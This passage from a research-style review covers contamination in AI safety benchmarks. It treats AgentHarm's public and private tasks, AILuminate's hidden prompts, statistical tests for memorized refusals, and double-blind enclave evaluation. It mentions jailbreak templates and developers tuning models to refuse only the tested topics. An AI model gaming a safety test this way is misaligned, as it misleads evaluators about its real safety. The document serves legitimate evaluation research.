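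Keeping the cues helps measure memorized refusals, as it does in a hand-written retro-holdout. The most useful prompts in SSP-Bench would be the direct ones from the first round of generation, before any feedback or selection for difficulty. A tester could put them through the four tests of Haimes and colleagues, alongside the prompts that served as examples. This would take much less work than writing a new set by hand.

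## Public and private tasks in AgentHarm

A benchmark's makers can write all the prompts together and keep some private, instead of writing a matching set later. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) did this in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search or email to carry out a task in several steps. The researchers came mainly from Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute. They tested models on both the public and the private tasks before releasing the benchmark, so its publication can't have caused any difference between the two sets of results.

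### How the tasks were written and divided

AgentHarm covers 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, with ten base tasks in each. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand because language models had produced unrealistic ones, and a second person reviewed each task. In one task, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. The tools are simulated, so the agent sends no real email. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, in this case an email to a consulate about a lost passport.

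Every base task comes in four variants: a detailed request, an open-ended one that omits some details, and a copy of each with a hint about which tool to use first. The resulting 440 tasks are split into a validation set of 44 (10 percent), a public test set of 264 (60 percent) and a private test set of 132 (30 percent). These numbers are consistent with assigning one, six and three base tasks per category to the three sets, and keeping all four variants of a task in the same set. If the variants had been in different sets, a developer who trained on the public tasks would also have trained on close copies of the private ones.

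The researchers ran the private tasks on their own deployment of the models on Microsoft's Azure cloud to keep the tasks from model developers. They also added a canary string to the public files. They doubt that memorizing the public tasks would help much, since grading them is more complex than checking for one right answer. But that argument applies only to a model that carries out the tasks. A model can decline in one sentence, and it could learn to decline these requests as easily as those in AdvBench.

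### Refusal rates before the release

The newest model in the private test dates from August 2024, two months before AgentHarm came out. The table shows refusal rates without any attack, in percent, and the old-new gap, calculated using the public tasks in place of the old prompts.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8 | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
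| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 49.2 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7 | 72.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1 | 64.4 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 73.5 | 11.7 |

These models are old, but their results are a useful baseline because they show how much results can differ between two sets by the same writers without exposure. Claude 3 Opus's gap is larger than any that Haimes and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. If models trained after the release had produced the same figures, many readers would take them as evidence that Anthropic had trained on the public tasks.

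The problem remains when two models are compared. With Claude 3 Opus as the supposedly exposed model and GPT-4o as the unexposed one, D is 18.8 points, although neither had seen the tasks. The difference between the sets seems to have affected only the Claude models, so D still includes it. An earlier model from the same developer would be a better comparison. If a new Claude model's refusal rate were also about 18 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, Claude 3 Opus's result would be a good reason not to attribute the gap to exposure.

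Part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the models. They appear to have used the developers' own interfaces for the public tasks and the separate deployment for the private ones. A filter or hidden instruction in only one of these could change the refusal rate.

The gap also depends on how the researchers made the request. When they forced Claude 3 Opus to call a tool, its gap shrank to 7.2 points. When they added a jailbreak template, the gap reversed, and the model refused 41.7 percent of the public tasks and 55.3 percent of the private ones. So even for a single model, the private tasks aren't consistently harder to refuse.

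### How many independent tasks there are

Chance could account for much of this. The standard error of a gap between two separate sets is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of independent tasks. For Claude 3 Opus, with 264 public and 132 private tasks, it is 4.6 points. The 18.5-point gap is then four standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

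But the four variants of a task, like AdvBench's near-duplicates, are not independent. A hint about which tool to call first hardly changes whether a request is harmful, so a model that declines one variant will usually decline the others. If it always treats all four alike, there are only 66 independent public tasks and 33 private ones. The standard error then doubles to 9.3 points, giving a margin of error of about ±18 points, and the gap is only just statistically significant.

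The truth probably lies between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between a model's responses to two variants of the same task, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would give Claude 3 Opus a standard error of 7.3 points and a margin of about ±14. Anyone with the model's replies to individual tasks could calculate ρ instead of assuming it.

GPT-4o's gap of almost zero is just as uncertain. If its responses to the variants are also correlated, the margin of error is about ±21 points, so the true gap could be substantial in either direction.

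The four Claude models don't provide four independent confirmations, even though three of them have the same gap of 11.7 points. All four faced the same tasks, and their developer probably trained them to follow similar policies. Suppose that five of the 33 private base tasks are borderline requests that Claude models tend to carry out, and that the public set happens to contain none. This chance difference would lower the private refusal rate of all four models by 15 points. Writing another 33 tasks would show whether the gap arose by chance in this way, but testing a fifth Claude model would not, because the same five tasks would lower its rate too.

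The average gap across the four models is 13.4 points. If their errors were independent, averaging would halve the standard error of a single model to about 4.6 points, and the gap would be clearly significant. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 8.5 points, only slightly lower than for one model, and the gap would not be significant.

AgentHarm has so few private tasks that it can reliably detect only large effects. At refusal rates like Claude 3 Opus's, and with correlated results across variants of the same task, the gap between public and private tasks would have to be about 26 points for an 80 percent chance of detection. Comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same tasks could reveal smaller effects, because some of the chance differences between the public and private tasks would cancel out.

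### Lower refusal rates without more harm

Andriushchenko and colleagues use the harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, as their main measure and refusal as a secondary one. Fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent an email to the right address, mostly determine the harm score, and a language model judges only narrow points. The table gives harm scores in percent for all tasks, then for only the tasks the model did not refuse.

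| Model | All public | All private | Public, not refused | Private, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 64.9 | 77.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 45.3 | 90.1 | 84.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1 | 12.8 | 61.7 | 40.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7 | 26.1 | 79.7 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4 | 15.8 | 72.2 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 12.0 | 91.0 | 37.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate was 11.7 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, but its harm score was also slightly lower. Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points, while its harm score rose by only 1.4. Only Claude 3 Sonnet had a noticeably higher harm score on the private tasks. For most of the Claude models, the gap between public and private tasks is therefore large when measured by refusals and almost absent when measured by harm scores.

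The last two columns show how this happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse 39 of the public tasks and completed them almost fully. It did not refuse 35 of the private tasks, but averaged only 37 percent on those. If each of the 35 had scored either 91 percent or zero, about 14 would have been real completions, and the other 21 replies would have neither refused nor done any harm. Those 14 would be 11 percent of the private tasks, compared with 15 percent for the public ones.

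The paper doesn't describe such replies for Claude, but it reports that GPT-4o sometimes wrote a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. The judge could easily mark that post as a non-refusal, although it is harmless. Broken tools are a less likely explanation, because with the jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 81 percent on the private tasks it did not refuse, nearly the same as on the public ones.

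### Models trained after the release

The researchers planned to use the private tasks to test later models and to track contamination. Several later tests used AgentHarm, but no one seems to have published a comparison of results on the public and private tasks for a model trained after October 2024.

The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 (US AISI, 2024). The British team's version of AgentHarm included unreleased tasks, but the model came out in the same month as the benchmark, too early for the benchmark's release to have affected the model. The evaluation also applied one jailbreak to public HarmBench prompts and to 46 private requests about crime and self-harm. The upgraded model complied with 77.8 percent of the public prompts and 71.8 percent of the private ones. Memorized refusals would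 make compliance lower on the public prompts, but the two sets were not matched, and with so few private requests a six-point difference is weak evidence. The British institute notes, about its own tests of software and reasoning skills, that comparing scores on public and private tasks would help measure the effect of training on public answers.

Later results cover only public tasks or don't name the split. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested newer models on 176 released tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 94.3 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 61.9 percent and GPT-5.2 48.9 percent. A Princeton leaderboard, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, lists results for older models, apparently on the same tasks, since every refusal rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 176. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o refused 47.2 percent. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.7 percentage points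 more, although it is more than a year newer and AgentHarm was public for most of that time. If OpenAI trained on these tasks, the training barely raised the refusal rate.

GPT-5.2 was much safer by the other measure, however, with a harm score of 10.1 percent compared with 46.6 percent for GPT-4o. One possible reason is OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards safe partial help over flat refusal. Exposure could also have taught the model to give harmless replies to these tasks, an effect that counting only refusals would not detect.

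Claude Opus 4.5 refused 94.3 percent of the harmful tasks and 27.8 percent of their harmless counterparts. General caution or a reaction to the topics would explain both figures, so the high refusal rate on harmful tasks isn't clear evidence of exposure. Memorization is still possible, because the harmless versions keep much of the original wording, and a refusal learned on one version could carry over to the other.

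xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30 percent on AgentHarm without jailbreaks, and zero on the company's own collection of several thousand harmful chat requests. The model therefore did worse on the public benchmark than on the internal one. The likeliest reason is the difference between agent tasks and chat. When Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks as plain chat requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50.0 to 72.7 percent.

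Anyone who runs the private tasks on a new model will need to choose carefully which public tasks to compare them with. The paper's public test set has 264 tasks, but Yildirim describes 176 tasks as the full set released with the standard testing software. The July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini refused 22.0 percent of the 264 in the paper and 16.5 percent of the 176 on the leaderboard. Its public refusal rate would therefore be 4.6 points above its private rate with the larger set and 0.9 points below it with the smaller. The release may also lack some categories, because the British institute's own version included self-harm, terrorism and violence, and the institute describes that version's categories as "distinct but overlapping" with the released ones.

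### GIM

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a newer benchmark, provides a larger baseline of the same kind, though it measures reasoning rather than refusals. It contains 820 problems written by experts for Meta, of which 615 are now public and 205 are private. All 820 were private until the researchers had finished testing, so no model could have trained on either set. They tested 22 models, many at several reasoning-length settings, for a total of 47 configurations. Scores on the two sets correlated at about 0.97.

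As with NOHARM, the correlation is a poor measure of the size of the gaps. Across the seven models in the AgentHarm table, refusal rates on public and private tasks have a correlation of 0.99, even though the gaps range from −1.5 to 18.5 points. The models differ so much from one another that they keep roughly the same order on both sets.

The size of the gaps in GIM is more informative. Patel and colleagues place the models on an ability scale that accounts for each problem's difficulty, and the models span about three units. The median gap between public and private scores was 0.13 units, and 5 percent of the configurations had gaps above about 0.45 units. For a typical problem on which a model earns half the credit, 0.13 units corresponds to about three percentage points.

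They plan to review any future model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. Judging by the published margins, that limit would be about 0.12 units, so roughly half of the configurations they tested would exceed it even without any exposure. The standard errors seem too small because the calculation treats five judges' scores of the same replies as independent, much like counting the four variants of an AgentHarm task as four tasks. If the judges' errors were fully shared, the limit would rise to about 0.26 units and the median gap would fall well within it.

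## Keeping half of the prompts secret: AILuminate and double-blind testing

AgentHarm has so few private tasks that only a large effect of exposure would show up in them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, has 12,000 hidden prompts in English alone. Its developer, MLCommons, is a nonprofit that grew out of a group running speed tests for AI systems. The MLCommons board includes people from universities and large companies.

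### How MLCommons made the two halves

MLCommons bought new prompts instead of collecting public ones. It chose three suppliers from more than 25 candidates, and each supplier wrote about a third of the prompts (Ghosh, Luger et al., *AILUMINATE*, 2025). The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, five of which can lead to physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violence, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, and weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as nerve gas. Another five are hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. The last two, pornographic content and specialized advice (for example on medicine or law), are hazards only in some settings. Some prompts ask outright for something harmful, while others add a simple excuse, such as a claim that the user is a safety researcher.

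The suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needs. MLCommons then drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can test their own systems on the practice set, while the official set stays secret and determines the published grade. MLCommons calls the practice set public, but only a tenth of it (1,200 prompts) is openly available, and the rest must be requested. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set.

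The contracts barred suppliers from licensing the same prompts to several customers, but suppliers could write variants of their own prompts and use language models, as long as they recorded doing so. MLCommons did not search the web for the finished prompts, so a few may resemble public ones. Still, recycled prompts should be far rarer than in SALAD-Bench.

AILuminate measures the share of replies that violate its standard. A model can avoid a violation without refusing, for example by including a disclaimer with medical advice. A group of language models judges the replies, and MLCommons compares the result with that of a reference, the weaker of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model gets "Very Good" if it has at most half as many violations as the reference, and "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many.

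The benchmark does not measure helpfulness, so the Llama model that Xue and colleagues tuned until it declined 96 percent of mathematics problems would probably earn an excellent grade.

### What developers may do with the practice prompts

MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice set, because a model trained on it may score well on those prompts without being safer in general. But it also offers the set for "iterative in-house alignment". A developer could use the set this way without training on it, by testing many versions of a model on the practice prompts and keeping the best one. Some of that version's advantage would be due to chance, but with 12,000 prompts the effect is small. If 20 equally safe versions each violate the standard in 5 percent of replies, the lowest violation rate measured on the practice set will be about 0.4 percentage points too low.

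It is less clear whether developers may legally train on the sample prompts. In a questionnaire about the benchmark's integrity, Ghosh and colleagues list a license that prohibits it, but elsewhere they give the license of the open tenth as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse material for any purpose if they credit the source. According to the questionnaire, MLCommons has no signed agreements with developers against training on the sample and adds no canary data that would reveal such training.

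The rules allow MLCommons to exclude a system whose developer raised its score without making it correspondingly safer, for example by tuning it to refuse questions on the tested topics. MLCommons may also publish a correction, restrict use of its trademarks or ban the system permanently, even for an accidental violation. It relies on unspecified technical measures and periodic declarations by developers to detect violations.

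### What a comparison of the two halves could measure

The gap between practice and official scores would be a natural technical check. Neither the paper nor MLCommons's FAQ reports this gap, and developers are not allowed to publish results from the online practice test under the MLCommons name. Grades alone would not reveal the gap. If the reference model violates the standard in 4 percent of replies, another model could violate it in 2.1 percent of replies on one half of the prompts and 5.9 percent on the other, and be graded "Good" on both.

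With the underlying percentages, AILuminate would allow a much cleaner comparison than a merged benchmark. In SALAD-Bench, recycled and generated questions differ in style, origin and probably difficulty. AILuminate's two halves have the same suppliers and mix of harms, so before anyone trains on either half, a model's true violation rate should differ between them only by chance. The table gives the margin of error on the gap between the halves, in percentage points, assuming replies to different prompts are independent.

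| Replies that violate the standard | One category, 1,000 prompts per half | All categories, 12,000 per half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±3.5 | ±1.0 |
| 5% | ±1.9 | ±0.6 |
| 1% | ±0.9 | ±0.3 |

A SALAD-Bench category of 300 questions had a margin of about ±5.5 points at a safety level similar to that in the middle row. For very safe models, however, even AILuminate has little room to show an effect within a category.

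Variants of the same request are a problem here, as they were in AdvBench. AgentHarm seems to keep all versions of a task in the same set, but Ghosh and colleagues say that prompts were drawn at random and don't say that variants stayed together. If a supplier wrote four versions of a request, some probably ended up in each half, and the gap between scores on the two halves would then understate the effect of training on the practice prompts. MLCommons required suppliers to hand over their templates, so it could leave out hidden prompts that have variants in the practice set.

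The judge could also create a gap, because MLCommons tuned it on replies to practice prompts and it may be more accurate on that half. A model that had seen neither half would show roughly the same error, which is a reason to compute D, the difference between two models' gaps.

The reserve prompts could reveal whether the official set has leaked. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons will introduce new prompts periodically and look for differences between results on new and old ones. The following violation rates are invented and assume that all three sets are equally difficult:

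| What happened in training | Practice | Official | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Training on practice prompts | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Training on practice and leaked official prompts | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Training on practice prompts, with an effect on all similar prompts | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Comparing only the practice and official sets would miss the leak in the third row. No comparison among these sets can distinguish the case in the last row from a model that has become safer.

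### How hidden prompts can leak

MLCommons tested some systems by sending the prompts to the developers' servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every such call gives the developer a chance to log the prompt. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in training data by accident.

Red-teaming prompts may be especially likely to do so. A developer that screens its logs for abuse would find many of the 12,000 prompts, and its safety team might use flagged requests as training examples without knowing they came from a benchmark. A leaked request for a bomb recipe is also more useful for training than a leaked mathematics problem without a solution, because the desired reply is obvious. The leak would affect the developer's next models but not the model under test, whose training is over.

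Testers can run open-weight models on their own machines, which keeps the prompts private, so leaks could favor hosted models. The effect would be larger in AILuminate because its grades depend on a comparison with open models. If a hosted model improved on leaked prompts and the open reference models did not, its grade could rise.

For proprietary models, testers have mostly relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. Alternatively, the developer can hand over the model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government program, tests models on unseen data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. Developers of leading chat models seldom give outsiders their weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

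### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model from 2025, in which neither side had to reveal its confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports two evaluations. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, used unreleased MLCommons prompts, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, supplied the software. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute had used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset.

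The evaluators saw their prompts and the model's replies but not its weights, which Google DeepMind kept private. Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies.

The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and even the machine's owner can't read the key. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. First, the processor produces a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. They then send the weights and the prompts to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs only programs that both parties have approved, and releases the results to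 whichever party they have chosen.

The parties may also want to hide some of their code, since a developer's program for running a model can contain trade secrets. But hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues would let a party black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include functions such as adding two arrays of numbers, but none that can send data elsewhere.

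The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini depends on Google's own software, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the reports on what the enclave was running.

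A further weakness is that Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. The pilot therefore gives weaker protection against deliberate copying than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. It is more convincing as protection against accidental logging, which is probably the more common danger, because the prompts never passed through the ordinary servers where a developer might log them.

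Trask and colleagues show that such a test is possible, but they do not report how many prompts the evaluators used, how often Gemini refused, or how the results compared with those on public prompts. They cite an estimate that encryption adds less than 5 percent in computing overhead, and they found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. The pilot used a single graphics processor, and they have yet to extend the method to the clusters that the largest models need.

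AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. If AVERI ran the practice prompts through the same enclave, it could compare a proprietary model's violation rates on the two sets without exposing the reserve. With 1,000 prompts from each set and violations in about 5 percent of replies, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±2 percentage points.

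### Kinds of contamination that secrecy doesn't prevent

Hiding a test keeps its prompts out of training data, but a model can gain an unfair advantage in other ways. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types and argue that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. They write mainly about tests of ability, but most of the types have a counterpart in refusal testing:

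| Type | What gives the model an advantage | Possible example in a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Training on a hidden prompt from a server log |
| Derivative | The source behind the item | Training on a forum post that a supplier turned into a prompt |
| Temporal | Later events that reveal the answer | Rare, because the right reply seldom depends on later events |
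| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Training on practice prompts from the same suppliers |
| Acquired | Information found during the test | An agent with web access finds a description of the test |

Distributional contamination is the most serious kind for AILuminate. The random split makes the halves as similar as possible, which a test for memorized refusals needs, but it also means that anything a model learns about the style of the practice prompts will help it on the hidden ones. A model that had learned the suppliers' favorite phrases would do better on both halves, as in the last row of the table of invented rates.

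To check for this, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance changes that should not affect what the test measures, such as new names or rewritten items, and reporting scores with and without them. Golchin and Wetter's rewording was such a test, although moving requests into fiction may have changed more than the style.

MLCommons could also keep all the prompts from one of AILuminate's three suppliers out of the next practice set. If training on the other two suppliers' practice prompts made a model safer on those suppliers' hidden prompts but not on the third supplier's, the model would have learned the two suppliers' style. Testing a model trained before the new practice set appeared would show how much of the difference came from the prompts' difficulty.

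Few developers or researchers discuss all of these threats. In an audit by Angulo and colleagues, two coders examined 41 documents, about half of them accompanying releases by seven organizations and the rest evaluation papers. None addressed all five types of threat. The coders often disagreed about individual documents, with a median agreement score of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so more detailed figures from this audit would be unreliable.

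### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct prompts they can't see. Young's paper describes a request for a refund used in its test of guard models, so readers can question whether a guard should block it. A similar mistake in AILuminate's official set could lower every model's score for years. After the official test, a developer receives only a grade report, not a list of the prompts its model failed.

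The practice set partly makes up for this, because both sets come from the same pool. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen practice prompts and found 20 that were harmless or in the wrong category, about 4 percent of the hidden prompts, give or take 2 percentage points, would probably have the same faults, though the reviewers couldn't tell which ones.

The judge's errors are harder to estimate from outside because MLCommons also keeps the judge secret, so that developers can't use it as a filter. Ghosh and colleagues write that it wrongly marks many safe replies as violations because it was tuned to miss as few real violations as possible. Yet their questionnaire gives a low rate for this same error, and nobody without access to the judge can check which statement is right.

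Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's prompts and answer keys private while publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose questions are secret but whose design and validation studies are public. AILuminate follows much of this model by publishing its hazard definitions and grading rules. Trust is still an issue because employees of AI companies help develop the benchmark, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. MLCommons did not share the hidden prompts widely within its working group, which reduces the risk that participants take them back to their employers.

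The advice for outside testers also conflicts with itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written by a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, notes that private questions or answers reduce the risk of contamination. It also tells testers to inspect a benchmark's items by hand where possible, which they can't do if the items are secret. Refusal testing is outside the document's scope, but the same conflict arises there.

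Hidden prompts also become more likely to leak with use, because each test through a developer's servers could expose them. Replacing them costs money and makes results harder to compare over time. Suppose MLCommons replaced a quarter of the official set, and models' violation rates were 4 percentage points higher on the new prompts than on the ones they replaced. A model's overall violation rate would rise by one point even if the model had not changed. Retesting the reference models on the new set would correct for this only if the new prompts were harder for them to the same degree.

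xAI and OpenAI have run safety tests on unpublished prompts of their own, though xAI also reports results on the public AgentHarm tasks. Such prompts are hidden from the public but not from the developer. An internal collection is less likely to reach a model through web pages. It doesn't rule out exposure, because the same company controls the training data and outsiders can't check whether the two overlap. The private split that Xie and colleagues suggest for SORRY-Bench would be better evidence, provided that someone other than the developer holds the prompts.
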